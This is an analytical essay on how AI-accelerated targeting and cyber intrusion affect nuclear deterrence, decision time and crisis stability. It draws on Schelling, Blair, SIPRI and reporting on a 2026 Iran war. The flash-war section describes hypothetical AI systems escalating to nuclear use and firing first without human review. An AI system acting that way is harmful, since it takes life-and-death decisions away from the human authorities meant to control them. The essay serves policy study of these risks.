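# How AI speed and cyber infiltration affect deterrence and crisis decisions

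## Deterrence, crisis stability and nuclear command systems

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it gained. Nuclear-armed states deter one another by threatening to retaliate. In a crisis, the threat holds only while leaders believe they would receive reliable warning, could decide in time and could get orders to weapons still able to fire. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects these beliefs by increasing how fast states can find targets, sort intelligence and plan strikes. Cyber intrusion affects them by giving one state access to the computers and links that another uses to command its forces. Strategists disagree about whether either technology makes nuclear war more likely, and much of the danger they describe begins in a conventional war.

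A deterrent threat needs capability, the physical means to hurt the attacker, and resolve, the will to use those means. The rival must also believe in both. A state with a large arsenal and a determined leader could still fail to deter a rival who thinks the leader would back down or the arsenal would be destroyed on the ground. In the United States, the capability consists of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) bases deterrence on a believable guarantee that those forces could strike no matter what had happened first.

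### Why a second strike removes the reward for attacking

The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to that guarantee. In 1953 the United States had 1,169 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 120, according to Michael Gerson's history in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). But American war plans sent the bombers to European bases to refuel and load their bombs, where they were parked close together, next to the fuel tanks and within Soviet range. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND research institute, calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers at those bases. The Soviet Union could therefore hope to escape much of the retaliation by striking first, even with about a tenth as many weapons.

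Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, removes a rival's hope of avoiding retaliation by striking first. If a state's missile submarines will survive any attack, the rival cannot protect its own cities by striking first, so it gains nothing by attacking first instead of waiting. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to develop the idea, concluded that a nuclear balance is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back, and that stability depends little on whether the two arsenals are equal in size.

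By the same reasoning, each side has an interest in the other having forces that can survive an attack. Schelling recalls that Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary in the 1960s, told senators he was pleased that the Soviet Union was building such forces. When some of them asked why he did not prefer an enemy he could disarm, McNamara answered that Soviet leaders would consider attacking only if they believed they were vulnerable to attack.

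Strategists use the word counterforce for attacks meant to destroy or disable an enemy's nuclear forces or their command. The definition includes command because a submarine that survives an attack will not retaliate if it never receives an order. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that weaknesses in command systems undermine many writers' assumption that a secure second strike is easy to obtain.

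### Crisis stability and the ways it fails

Crisis stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first during a crisis. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, proposes a narrower definition in a chapter of Colby and Gerson, in which a crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Acton credits the wider definition to Edward Warner, a US negotiator on the New START arms treaty, but later writers tend to cite Acton for it. Examples include *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), a wargame study, and *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026).

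A state that is losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to halt an invasion even if it does not fear a nuclear attack. This is a failure of crisis stability in the wider sense but not in Acton's, and it calls for a different remedy, such as a more even conventional balance. A state that fears a first strike needs forces that can survive, sturdier command systems and better warning. Faster attacks and penetrated command networks mainly affect states that fear a first strike, so Acton's definition is better suited to studying them.

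Acton thinks a state that fears a first strike is more likely to fire a few weapons to scare its rival into backing down than to launch an all-out attack. The historical record contains only milder reactions. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the US East Coast, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and dispersed planes from them. Dispersal protects forces, but a rival may read it as preparation for an attack. It can also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, especially if leaders have given subordinate commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions (predelegation).

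Critics have long complained that the concept misidentifies the causes of war. Wohlstetter himself, writing with Stephen Prowse in 1988, rejected the idea that countries attack mainly because they mistakenly expect an attack. Acton accepts that political disputes cause wars. He argues only that once a dispute has made nuclear use a real possibility, neither side should feel pressure to fire because the other might. A harder objection comes from some American strategists, who want adversaries to worry about a disarming strike because a worried adversary may think twice before starting a war or making nuclear threats. The disagreement depends on whether fear does more to restrain a state before a crisis than to make it quick to fire during one, and there has never been a nuclear exchange that could provide evidence.

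Writers on escalation classify it by intent. Escalation is deliberate when someone chooses to cross a threshold because crossing it seems worthwhile. In May 2025, during a conflict that lasted only days, India launched airstrikes deep into Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists the episode among current nuclear risks.

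Inadvertent escalation results from deliberate military acts that affect the rival in ways nobody intended. For example, one side in a conventional war might attack a satellite to blind the other side's conventional forces. If the satellite also watches for nuclear missiles, the victim may conclude that a nuclear strike is on its way. Sharing sensors, links or weapons between conventional and nuclear missions is called entanglement. *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies, treats such misreadings as most likely early in a war.

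Accidental escalation starts from an error or a breakdown. The same essay cites a case from Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota. Alerts spread to other bases in the region, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake. An officer caught the error before the nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

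### From sensor to launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, links, centres and people that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 separate systems for the American version, on the ground, in the air and in space. NC3 must deliver an authorised order under any conditions and must never allow an unauthorised or accidental launch, and these two demands are in tension.

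The chain begins with satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and radars that track objects in flight. Officers at a warning centre compare the readings and judge whether they show an attack, a test or a fault. If the event looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, who describe and assess the possible attack (Congressional Research Service, 2020). They also advise on responses, but the president alone decides, and the advisers must then transmit the decision. Launch crews at missile sites, in submarines and on bombers check that the order is authentic and carry it out.

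Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises and a few minutes in others. The short cases involve launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before the attacking weapons land.

AI could be used near the start of this chain, to process sensor data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms, so these uses could make warnings more reliable.

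At a later stage, data fusion combines satellite, radar and other intelligence into one picture. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for such technology, meant to find connections that human analysts would miss. The combined picture could then feed a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information, assesses a situation or recommends actions to a human who decides. Agahi has doubts about both because recognising a threat is harder than recognising a launch and takes political and military context that the software may lack.

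Conventional targeting lies outside NC3 but can affect it, because some targets that software identifies may also serve nuclear forces. The US military used AI to identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which greatly shortened the process. Agahi cites the February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of relying on machine assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The software's role in that strike is still disputed.

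Accounts differ on how far AI has entered nuclear systems, but much of the difference may be because most of this AI sits in neighbouring systems that supply the nuclear ones with information. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, found no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes nuclear uses of AI as a lower priority at the Pentagon, although AI is entering NC3 cybersecurity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) described AI as already supporting intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise.

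Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not cover the steps leading up to that decision. Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, argues that the gravest risks may lie in those earlier steps, where AI shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions. If so, the agreement would address only part of the risk.

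### Intrusion that spies, disables or falsifies

A cyber vulnerability is a flaw that could let an intruder read or falsify a system's data, or disable the system. A cyber exploit is a means of using such a flaw in a rival's system.

An intruder who is spying copies information, such as where mobile missiles are hidden or how a rival raises its alert level, and leaves the system working. That information can calm a crisis if it shows that the other side is not preparing to attack, but it can also help a planner prepare a counterforce strike. An intruder who disables a system can stop a warning from arriving or cut forces off from the leaders who command them. An intruder who falsifies data can make a screen show missiles that do not exist or hide real ones in flight.

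The roundtable's *Introduction* treats attacks that disconnect forces or degrade their information as possible in principle, and a stronger claim would be hard to support. Schneider and colleagues point out that researchers lack a large set of known attacks on NC3 to analyse, and that the technical details of what would work are probably secret. Much of the evidence therefore comes from wargames, in which people react to intrusions the designers invented.

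### From surprise attack to digital command

Concern about command systems grew out of an older fear of surprise attack. In 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned President Eisenhower that the vulnerability of American bombers tempted the Soviet Union to strike. Two years later the Gaither Committee recommended measures to get perhaps 500 armed bombers into the air within the available warning time. Eisenhower saw the appeal of launching bombers early, because they could still turn back but might be destroyed if they stayed on the ground.

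Quick reaction made errors more dangerous. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested against American flights of nuclear-armed aircraft over the Arctic. He said that meteors and electronic disturbances produced images on Soviet radars too, and that if both sides sent up bombers in response, the crews would meet over the ice and each would conclude that the other was attacking.

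Admiral Arleigh Burke, who headed the US Navy, described the same problem from the leader's point of view. A leader who receives uncertain indications of an attack may lose the missiles in their silos by waiting, but would start a war by launching on false information. Burke proposed putting missiles on submarines, which would "gain time to think in periods of tension". His argument has lasted, although the Navy had an interest in promoting submarines because it was competing with the Air Force for money at the time.

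Meanwhile, the United States and Canada began building a line of early-warning radars in 1955, the first part of American NC3, according to Larsen (2020). The first satellite of the Defense Support Program, a US system that watches for missile launches, followed in 1970. The last major upgrade of the Cold War came in the early 1980s.

Computers introduced the worry that intruders could break into nuclear command systems. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager accidentally hacks into a US nuclear command system and nearly starts a war. After the film, Ronald Reagan ordered a review of the real system's weaknesses, which led to the 1984 directive NSDD-145. Schneider and colleagues regard the directive as the first major warning about cyber operations and nuclear stability. It cautioned that the technology for exploiting electronic systems was widespread and that foreign nations were using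 it extensively.

In 1987 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, connected this weakness to the fears of the 1950s. He thought superpowers might fear so much for their command systems that they would "take seriously the need to strike first". He also thought a vulnerable command system could tempt an adversary to attack it directly for purely military ends.

A US modernisation programme that began in 2017 devotes more than $77 billion to replacing old analog equipment in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) with digital computers and communications. Schneider and colleagues find this puzzling, because most scholars of the subject consider cyber vulnerabilities in NC3 the most dangerous consequence of the digital revolution. The Pentagon responds that the old components are wearing out, and that a command system that fails from age would not deter anyone.

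### Retaliation, information and time

A leader in Burke's position needs to trust three things: that the country can retaliate, that its warning information is accurate, and that there is time to check it. Retaliation depends on weapons that survive an attack and communication links that still reach them. Accurate information means that a warning describes a real attack and that silence means there is none. Decision time is the interval between a leader learning of a possible attack and the last moment at which forces can still carry out a chosen response. These kinds of trust depend on one another. A leader who is sure of retaliating can wait for a second radar to confirm what the first one shows, but one who has come to doubt it may feel unable to wait, even if the missiles' flight time is unchanged.

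## How AI changes the time available in a crisis

How long a leader has to decide depends only partly on a weapon's flight time. Before a state can reply to an attack, people must detect it, assess the evidence, consult one another, choose a response, transmit the order and execute it. A state's own AI could leave more time for the choice by speeding up several of these steps, while a rival's AI could leave less by speeding up the attack.

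### From launch to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) sets out minute by minute how the United States would respond to a Russian missile attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, campaigned against launching on warning.

| Step | Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | An infrared satellite sees the missile's exhaust |
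| Assessment | 1–4, then 10–15 | Warning teams judge the satellite data; later, ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| Consultation | 4–10 | Staff reach the president and any available advisers, and a commander briefs them |
| Choice | 10–17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and decides |
| Transmission | 17–20 | The Pentagon war room verifies the president's identity and sends the order |
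| Execution | 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and land-based missiles leave their silos |

The first Russian warheads would land between minutes 27 and 30. Before then, the war room needs about three minutes, the crews need about two to authenticate the order and prepare to fire, and the missiles need five to leave their silos, so the president would have to decide by about minute 17. A president who learned of the attack between minutes 4 and 9 would have 8 to 13 minutes to decide, with about seven left after the briefing.

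Other estimates are lower. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. A timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives the president two or three minutes at best, but that covers only the time to weigh options after officers have determined that an attack is under way.

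Software could save the most time in the first ten minutes, when people interpret data, contact one another and prepare a briefing. If it halved the nine minutes between detection and the end of the briefing, the president could start weighing options around minute 5 or 6 instead of minute 10. But it could not make the missiles visible to radar any sooner. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) explains that US procedure requires confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The president would therefore spend most of the extra minutes with evidence from only one kind of sensor.

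Earlier gains in warning time came from sensors that could detect missiles from farther away. The first American early-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, predicted that detecting Soviet missiles during their launch phase would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before they were destroyed. Satellites that detect missile exhaust a minute after launch now give nearly twice as much notice as those radars did, a larger gain than any plausible improvement in data processing would provide.

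New weapons could eliminate some of the time gained. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast to reach their targets undetected. Chambers and colleagues say current sensors may also report fast manoeuvring vehicles too late.

Chambers and colleagues also object to treating the decision as a countdown. Their study, written for Congress at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, recommended keeping the option of prompt launch. They argue that a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons and keep gathering information, and that officials would go back and forth between assessing the attack and developing responses. The deadline at minute 17 matters mainly for missiles in silos, which cannot move. Blair's timeline supports this, since American submarines would start firing only at minutes 35 to 40,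 after the first Russian warheads had landed. Letting the deadline pass would give a president the time to think that Burke hoped submarines would provide.

### Faster analysis and faster attack

The same AI technology can give one leader more time to decide and another less. A leader's decision time is roughly the time between the first visible sign of an attack and the attack's arrival (the warning time), minus the time the leader's own side needs to process the warning and carry out an order. A state controls how quickly it processes warnings and carries out orders, but its rival strongly influences the warning time.

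In an invented example from a conventional war, each side's preparations for a strike become visible ten hours before the strike lands. The other side's staff needs four hours to notice and assess them, and its forces need one hour to carry out an order, which leaves its leader five hours to decide. Suppose AI can cut the staff's work to half an hour and the visible preparations to three hours.

When neither state has adopted AI, each has five hours to decide. If only one adopts it, that state has eight and a half hours and its rival has minus two, meaning the strike lands before the rival can assess it and respond. If both adopt it, each has an hour and a half. Each state therefore gains time by adopting AI, whether or not its rival does, but both end up with less time than if neither had adopted it.

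The result depends on AI shortening attacks by more than it shortens the defender's work. That condition could easily hold in conventional operations, where finding targets and planning strikes take up much of the time before an attack. It does not hold for a ballistic missile already in flight, because software cannot change its flight time. Two nuclear powers that used AI only to process missile warnings could therefore both gain time.

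Conventional operations can still affect nuclear decisions. For this reason, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) concentrates on AI outside nuclear systems. Because of entanglement, a faster conventional campaign could force leaders to decide quickly whether their nuclear forces are under attack, even though no nuclear missile has been launched.

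SIPRI expects AI's effect on decision time to vary with how a state keeps its weapons. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, so a hurried misjudgment could lead quickly to nuclear use. China and India normally store warheads apart from their launchers, and France has no launch-on-warning policy, which gives all three more time to discover a mistake. But missiles between neighbours such as India and Pakistan have a short flight, so warning time is brief however slowly the two states prepare their own weapons. SIPRI explains how AI could affect decision time but does not measure how much time any leader has lost.

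In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expected well-designed automation in nuclear operations to give leaders more time. But they also expected the need to fight at machine speed in conventional war to make unintended escalation more likely.

When AI saves a state time, the people making decisions may not get more time to decide. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent scarcity of time, as in missile warning, from scarcity that commanders create by making people keep pace with machines. Its example of the second comes from the magazines +972 and Local Call, whose anonymous Israeli military sources described AI systems that selected bombing targets in Gaza. One source said output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another described spending about 20 seconds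 on each target before authorising a strike. If these accounts are accurate, the army used the time it saved to approve more targets rather than to examine each one for longer.

### Flash wars and the trading halt

A "flash war" would be a conflict in which automated systems on both sides react to one another and escalate before people can intervene. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, illustrates the idea with a fictional crisis in 2030. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. China's command software treats the collision as a deliberate provocation and recommends sending drones and mobilising missile defences. Taiwan's systems detect these moves and automatically deploy coastal missile batteries. Each side's software treats the other's precautions as preparations for attack, and within 48 hours the two sides are in a limited nuclear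 exchange. (Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and Johnson does not explain who fires at whom.)

The early steps are plausible because they need only a misread signal and standing permission to move forces. The later ones are harder to accept because forty-eight hours is a long time for a computer and would allow many calls between governments. Johnson addresses this by assuming that both sides value a fast response over diplomacy, but that assumption is about people, not software. Johnson also cites a Taiwan wargame at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which showed that escalation could spiral quickly as each side crossed red lines it did not know about. The players were people, so the pattern does not depend on automation.

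In Johnson's second scenario, a US warship's AI mistakes a Chinese reconnaissance swarm for an attack and fires first. China's systems recommend a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before human operators fully understand the situation. This is closer to a true flash war, since a machine opens fire. But for the crisis to go nuclear, China would have to act on a software recommendation without real political review, contrary to the position Xi Jinping took with Joe Biden in 2024.

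The name comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss, largely within half an hour. An automated program had been selling a large block of stock-index futures when investors were already nervous. High-speed trading programs passed the contracts rapidly back and forth while other buyers withdrew. Prices began to recover after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused futures trading for five seconds.

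The crash is good evidence for one part of the flash-war argument. Programs that each follow a sensible rule for their owner can together produce an outcome that no owner wants, and do so faster than people can work out what is happening. Military systems authorized to jam, intercept or return fire could interact in the same way, most likely in cyberspace, in the air or at sea.

The comparison is weaker on how such an episode would end. An exchange has the authority to halt everyone who trades on it at once. It can also cancel trades, as American exchanges did that day for trades at the most extreme prices. No one has that authority over two states at war, and no one can undo a missile strike. A state that pauses on its own also lets its rival act in the meantime, whereas a trader knows during a halt that everyone else has stopped too.

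The nearest substitutes are rules that each state imposes on itself and channels that both states agree to use. Johnson proposes requiring several human confirmations before a high-stakes military action, and SIPRI suggests hotlines and notification arrangements. There is also some physical delay, because ships and aircraft take time to move even when software gives the order at once. The most important halt already exists for nuclear weapons, since a launch requires a human order. That requirement would stop an automated exchange from going nuclear by itself, but it would not give a leader back the time lost while conventional forces were exchanging fire.

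### Maven and the war on Iran

The 2026 war on Iran provides the best public evidence of how AI affects the pace of a large campaign. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. An operator can select a target the software has detected, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order a strike and watch the result. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which it calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before.

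The speed seems to come from automating work that analysts used to do by hand, especially gathering data. In an earlier exercise, in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the main targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such tools analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

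The pace fell after the first day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 13,000 targets after a month, or about 430 a day. The first day was faster partly because the United States had prepared for it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, keeps a list of fixed Iranian targets compiled over decades. Maven could speed up assigning weapons to those targets, but most of the work of finding them may have been done long before. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed.

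One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead and Iranian state media reported 182, according to Egypt Independent. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed play areas and brightly painted walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target in its targeting data.

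Accounts of the software's role conflict. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for missing the changes, and thought AI might have caught the error by comparing old and new images or searching the internet. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but nobody saw the analyst's note because the military's systems were not connected. Later reports by Bloomberg were more critical of the software. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of one of them, lists excessive reliance on Maven among the causes Pentagon investigators identified, along with faulty intelligence and outdated images. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab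 Strike* (2026). The view that a human made the final call is the opinion of David Petraeus, a retired general, and not a finding of the inquiry.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so the cause is still unsettled.

Haste alone cannot explain the error, because the wrong label had gone uncorrected for about a decade. Albergotti also describes a human review of targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, far longer than the 20 seconds reported from Gaza. A fast campaign could still have made the error harder to catch by giving reviewers more targets to check in the same period. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such mistakes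 if it copies current procedures.

The Iran campaign shows that a military with this software can sustain hundreds of strikes a day with far fewer staff, and that a defender facing it may have very little time. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was among those killed in the first 24 hours. Chambers and colleagues had judged an attack on national leaders the most worrying threat to decision time. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and its forces were not using comparable software to strike back at the same pace. The war therefore provides little evidence about how a nuclear-armed government would behave under similar pressure, or about what would happen if both sides sped up their attacks. The speed of the strikes did not bring a quick victory. Central Command had reportedly almost run out of designated targets by July, but Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in November.

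### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is closer to the case that worries strategists, because both sides had nuclear weapons and used drones and modern surveillance. Saima Afzal, a researcher on South Asian security, argues in Foreign Policy In Focus that AI-enabled systems are shortening the time for decisions in such crises. Afzal writes that drones monitored movements across the border in near real time, and that in at least one phase rapid detection sped up alerts and shortened the time between observation and response. Political leaders and military commanders kept control throughout, and the two sides contained the escalation.

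This is weak evidence for an effect of AI. Afzal's article is an opinion piece that cites no documents, gives no alert times and does not identify the software involved. Drones with ordinary cameras and good radio links could also have produced faster alerts. The crisis does show that two nuclear-armed states can fight at a fast pace for several days and stop, but not how close either came to a nuclear decision. India's practice of storing warheads separately may have kept its nuclear forces out of the fast-moving part of the conflict.

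### Where AI could buy time

The largest gains in time are likely to come before a launch. During the Cold War, according to Chambers and colleagues, watch teams across the US government tracked the daily routine of Soviet nuclear forces to recognise unusual activity early. That practice has declined. Software that compares new satellite images with a base's normal pattern could restore some of this monitoring without thousands of analysts. A few hours' notice that a rival was dispersing its missiles, or a reliable indication that it was not, would help a leader more than two minutes saved after a launch.

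A clear visual display of a missile attack could also shorten the president's briefing and leave more of the remaining minutes for deliberation. In the most urgent cases, a president would learn about an attack by voice or video conference. Chambers and colleagues contrast this with the visual models that officials use when a hurricane is approaching, and report that the Air Force was already leading work on a decision-support tool in 2019.

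Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster processing of missile warnings would give leaders more time. A system that has been right in almost every test can still be wrong about a real launch. It may also make errors that no person would make, and its output may come without an explanation. Since a mistake could start a nuclear war, officers would have to check the output, which could use up all the time the system saved.

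How serious this objection is depends on what the software replaces. If officers run their usual checks while the software works alongside them, it doesn't slow them down, but it saves time only if they are willing to act on its answer before finishing those checks. The safest way to save time is therefore to use the software for tasks where a person can verify the result at a glance, such as retrieving the right satellite image, or where an error would do little harm, such as drafting the first version of a briefing.

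AI is more likely to give decision-makers extra time in missile warning than in targeting. When Maven or the systems reported from Gaza saved analysts time, commanders could use it to strike more targets, but a warning centre cannot choose how many missile launches it has to assess.

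## Why less time can increase the incentive to strike first

A leader who has no time to check a warning faces the dilemma Burke described, and must either launch on uncertain evidence or risk losing forces by waiting. Launching looks safer the more damage a first strike would prevent and the more likely the rival is to attack. The rival weighs the same things, so part of the danger comes from what each side thinks the other fears.

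Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two sides that both prefer peace could reason their way into war. The RAND paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960.

### Fear of the other side's fear

Schelling imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and either might fire in self-defence. This is the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side may attack because it fears that the other fears an attack.

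Game theorists call this kind of choice a Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating, but either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts that the other will cooperate goes after a hare. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) uses the same structure to measure how strongly a crisis tempts governments to attack.

Schelling used a simple game to test whether such fears would build on each other until someone fires, and found that they did not. In the game, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake, and both sides know these chances.

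If the chance is 20 percent on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. At 80 percent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Attacking becomes the better choice above 50 percent. If only one side is above 50 percent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side foresees this and attacks too. If both are below 50 percent, further reasoning about what the other side expects doesn't change either decision, because both can see that neither has enough reason to attack.

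To get a gradual spiral, Schelling had to add an assumption, such as nervousness that makes people more likely to shoot or a warning system that can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one. A government that fears an attack can demand less evidence before it launches, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and may also demand less evidence. Shorter decision time could start the same spiral, because a government with less time to collect evidence may have to act on less of it.

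How far the spiral goes depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each government's chance of a mistaken launch rises by half a percentage point for every point the other's rises. If a fault adds 3 points to one side's chance, that side's chance ends up 4 points higher and its rival's 2 points higher. If each reacts by 0.9 of a point instead, the same fault raises the two chances by nearly 16 points and just over 14. If each reacts by a full point or more, the spiral does not settle.

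Schelling calculated that if two sides were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to have identical warning systems, they would do best with none, because neither could then launch on a false alarm. This holds only if both sides value peace more than a successful surprise attack. An agreement to make the systems less sensitive would be hard to enforce, because a rival can see a radar but not how long officers will wait to be sure an attack is real. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's alert system, but also warned that some technical improvements could lead both sides to choose settings that cause more false alarms.

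### Strike now or verify: an illustrative model

A simple calculation shows where time enters the decision. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration. A government has an unconfirmed warning and can either strike at once or take time to verify it. Four quantities matter:

- L1 is the government's loss if it strikes first.
- L2 is its larger loss if the rival strikes first.
- p is the chance that the rival attacks.
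- r is the chance that the government loses its forces while it waits to verify.

Striking now costs L1. Verifying costs nothing if no attack is coming. If one is coming, the government loses L2 if its forces are destroyed before it can use them, and L1 if they are not. The expected cost of verifying is therefore

p × [r × L2 + (1 − r) × L1].

If the government is certain to lose its forces by waiting (r = 1), the expected loss from verifying is p × L2, and striking has a lower expected loss once p exceeds L1/L2. The table sets L2 at 100 and compares two values of L1 and two values of r. The last column gives the value of p above which striking has the lower expected loss.

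| L1 (cost of striking) | r | Cost of verifying when p = 0.7 | Cheaper choice when p = 0.7 | Striking is cheaper above p = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | 44.8 | Verify | 0.94 |
| 60 | 0.9 | 67.2 | Strike | 0.63 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 63.7 | Verify | 0.99 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 69.3 | Verify | 0.91 |

The government's beliefs about its rival and the damage that a first strike would prevent are the same in the first two rows. Only the danger of waiting changes, and this makes striking the less damaging choice in the second row. The switch happens when r reaches about 0.64.

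A lack of time raises r only if the forces are vulnerable. Suppose an attack has a 95 percent chance of arriving before the government finishes checking. If it would then have a 95 percent chance of destroying the government's forces, r is about 0.9. If the forces are submarines at sea and the chance of destroying them is only 10 percent, r is about 0.1, and verifying has the lower expected loss even though the government has just as little time. Schelling likewise expected secure forces on both sides to reduce the need to react quickly to a possible false alarm.

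If most of the rival's forces would survive a first strike, L1 is nearly as high as L2. Raising L1 from 60 to 90 to represent this case raises the threshold for striking from 0.6 to 0.9 when r = 1. Speed also has less effect. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the threshold by about 31 percentage points when L1 is 60, but by only 8 when L1 is 90.

The model simplifies by assuming that verification always gives the right answer and that a government whose forces survive the wait can still limit its losses to L1. The second assumption is reasonable if the warning concerns preparations for an attack, but too optimistic once the rival's missiles are in the air, because a counterstrike would then hit empty launchers. A more realistic model would assign higher losses to waiting in that case. However, the model counts only damage, not the horror of starting a nuclear war by mistake, which would make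 many leaders wait longer.

### Finding mobile launchers and submarines

Missiles on trucks and submarines are hard to destroy mainly because they are hard to find. AI could therefore lower L1 for a state that uses it to track them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how this might work on land. Drones would watch the areas where launchers move, and software would combine the drones' images with other intelligence to follow the launchers in near real time. Fast and accurate conventional weapons could then attack them.

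A navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to detect missile submarines passing through. Software could suggest where to search and help track a submarine after first contact. Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research project, collected ocean data and tried to train software to outperform people at tracking. Horowitz and colleagues add that autonomous vessels built for conventional war could shadow or attack missile submarines. A search begun for conventional reasons could therefore threaten the other side's nuclear forces.

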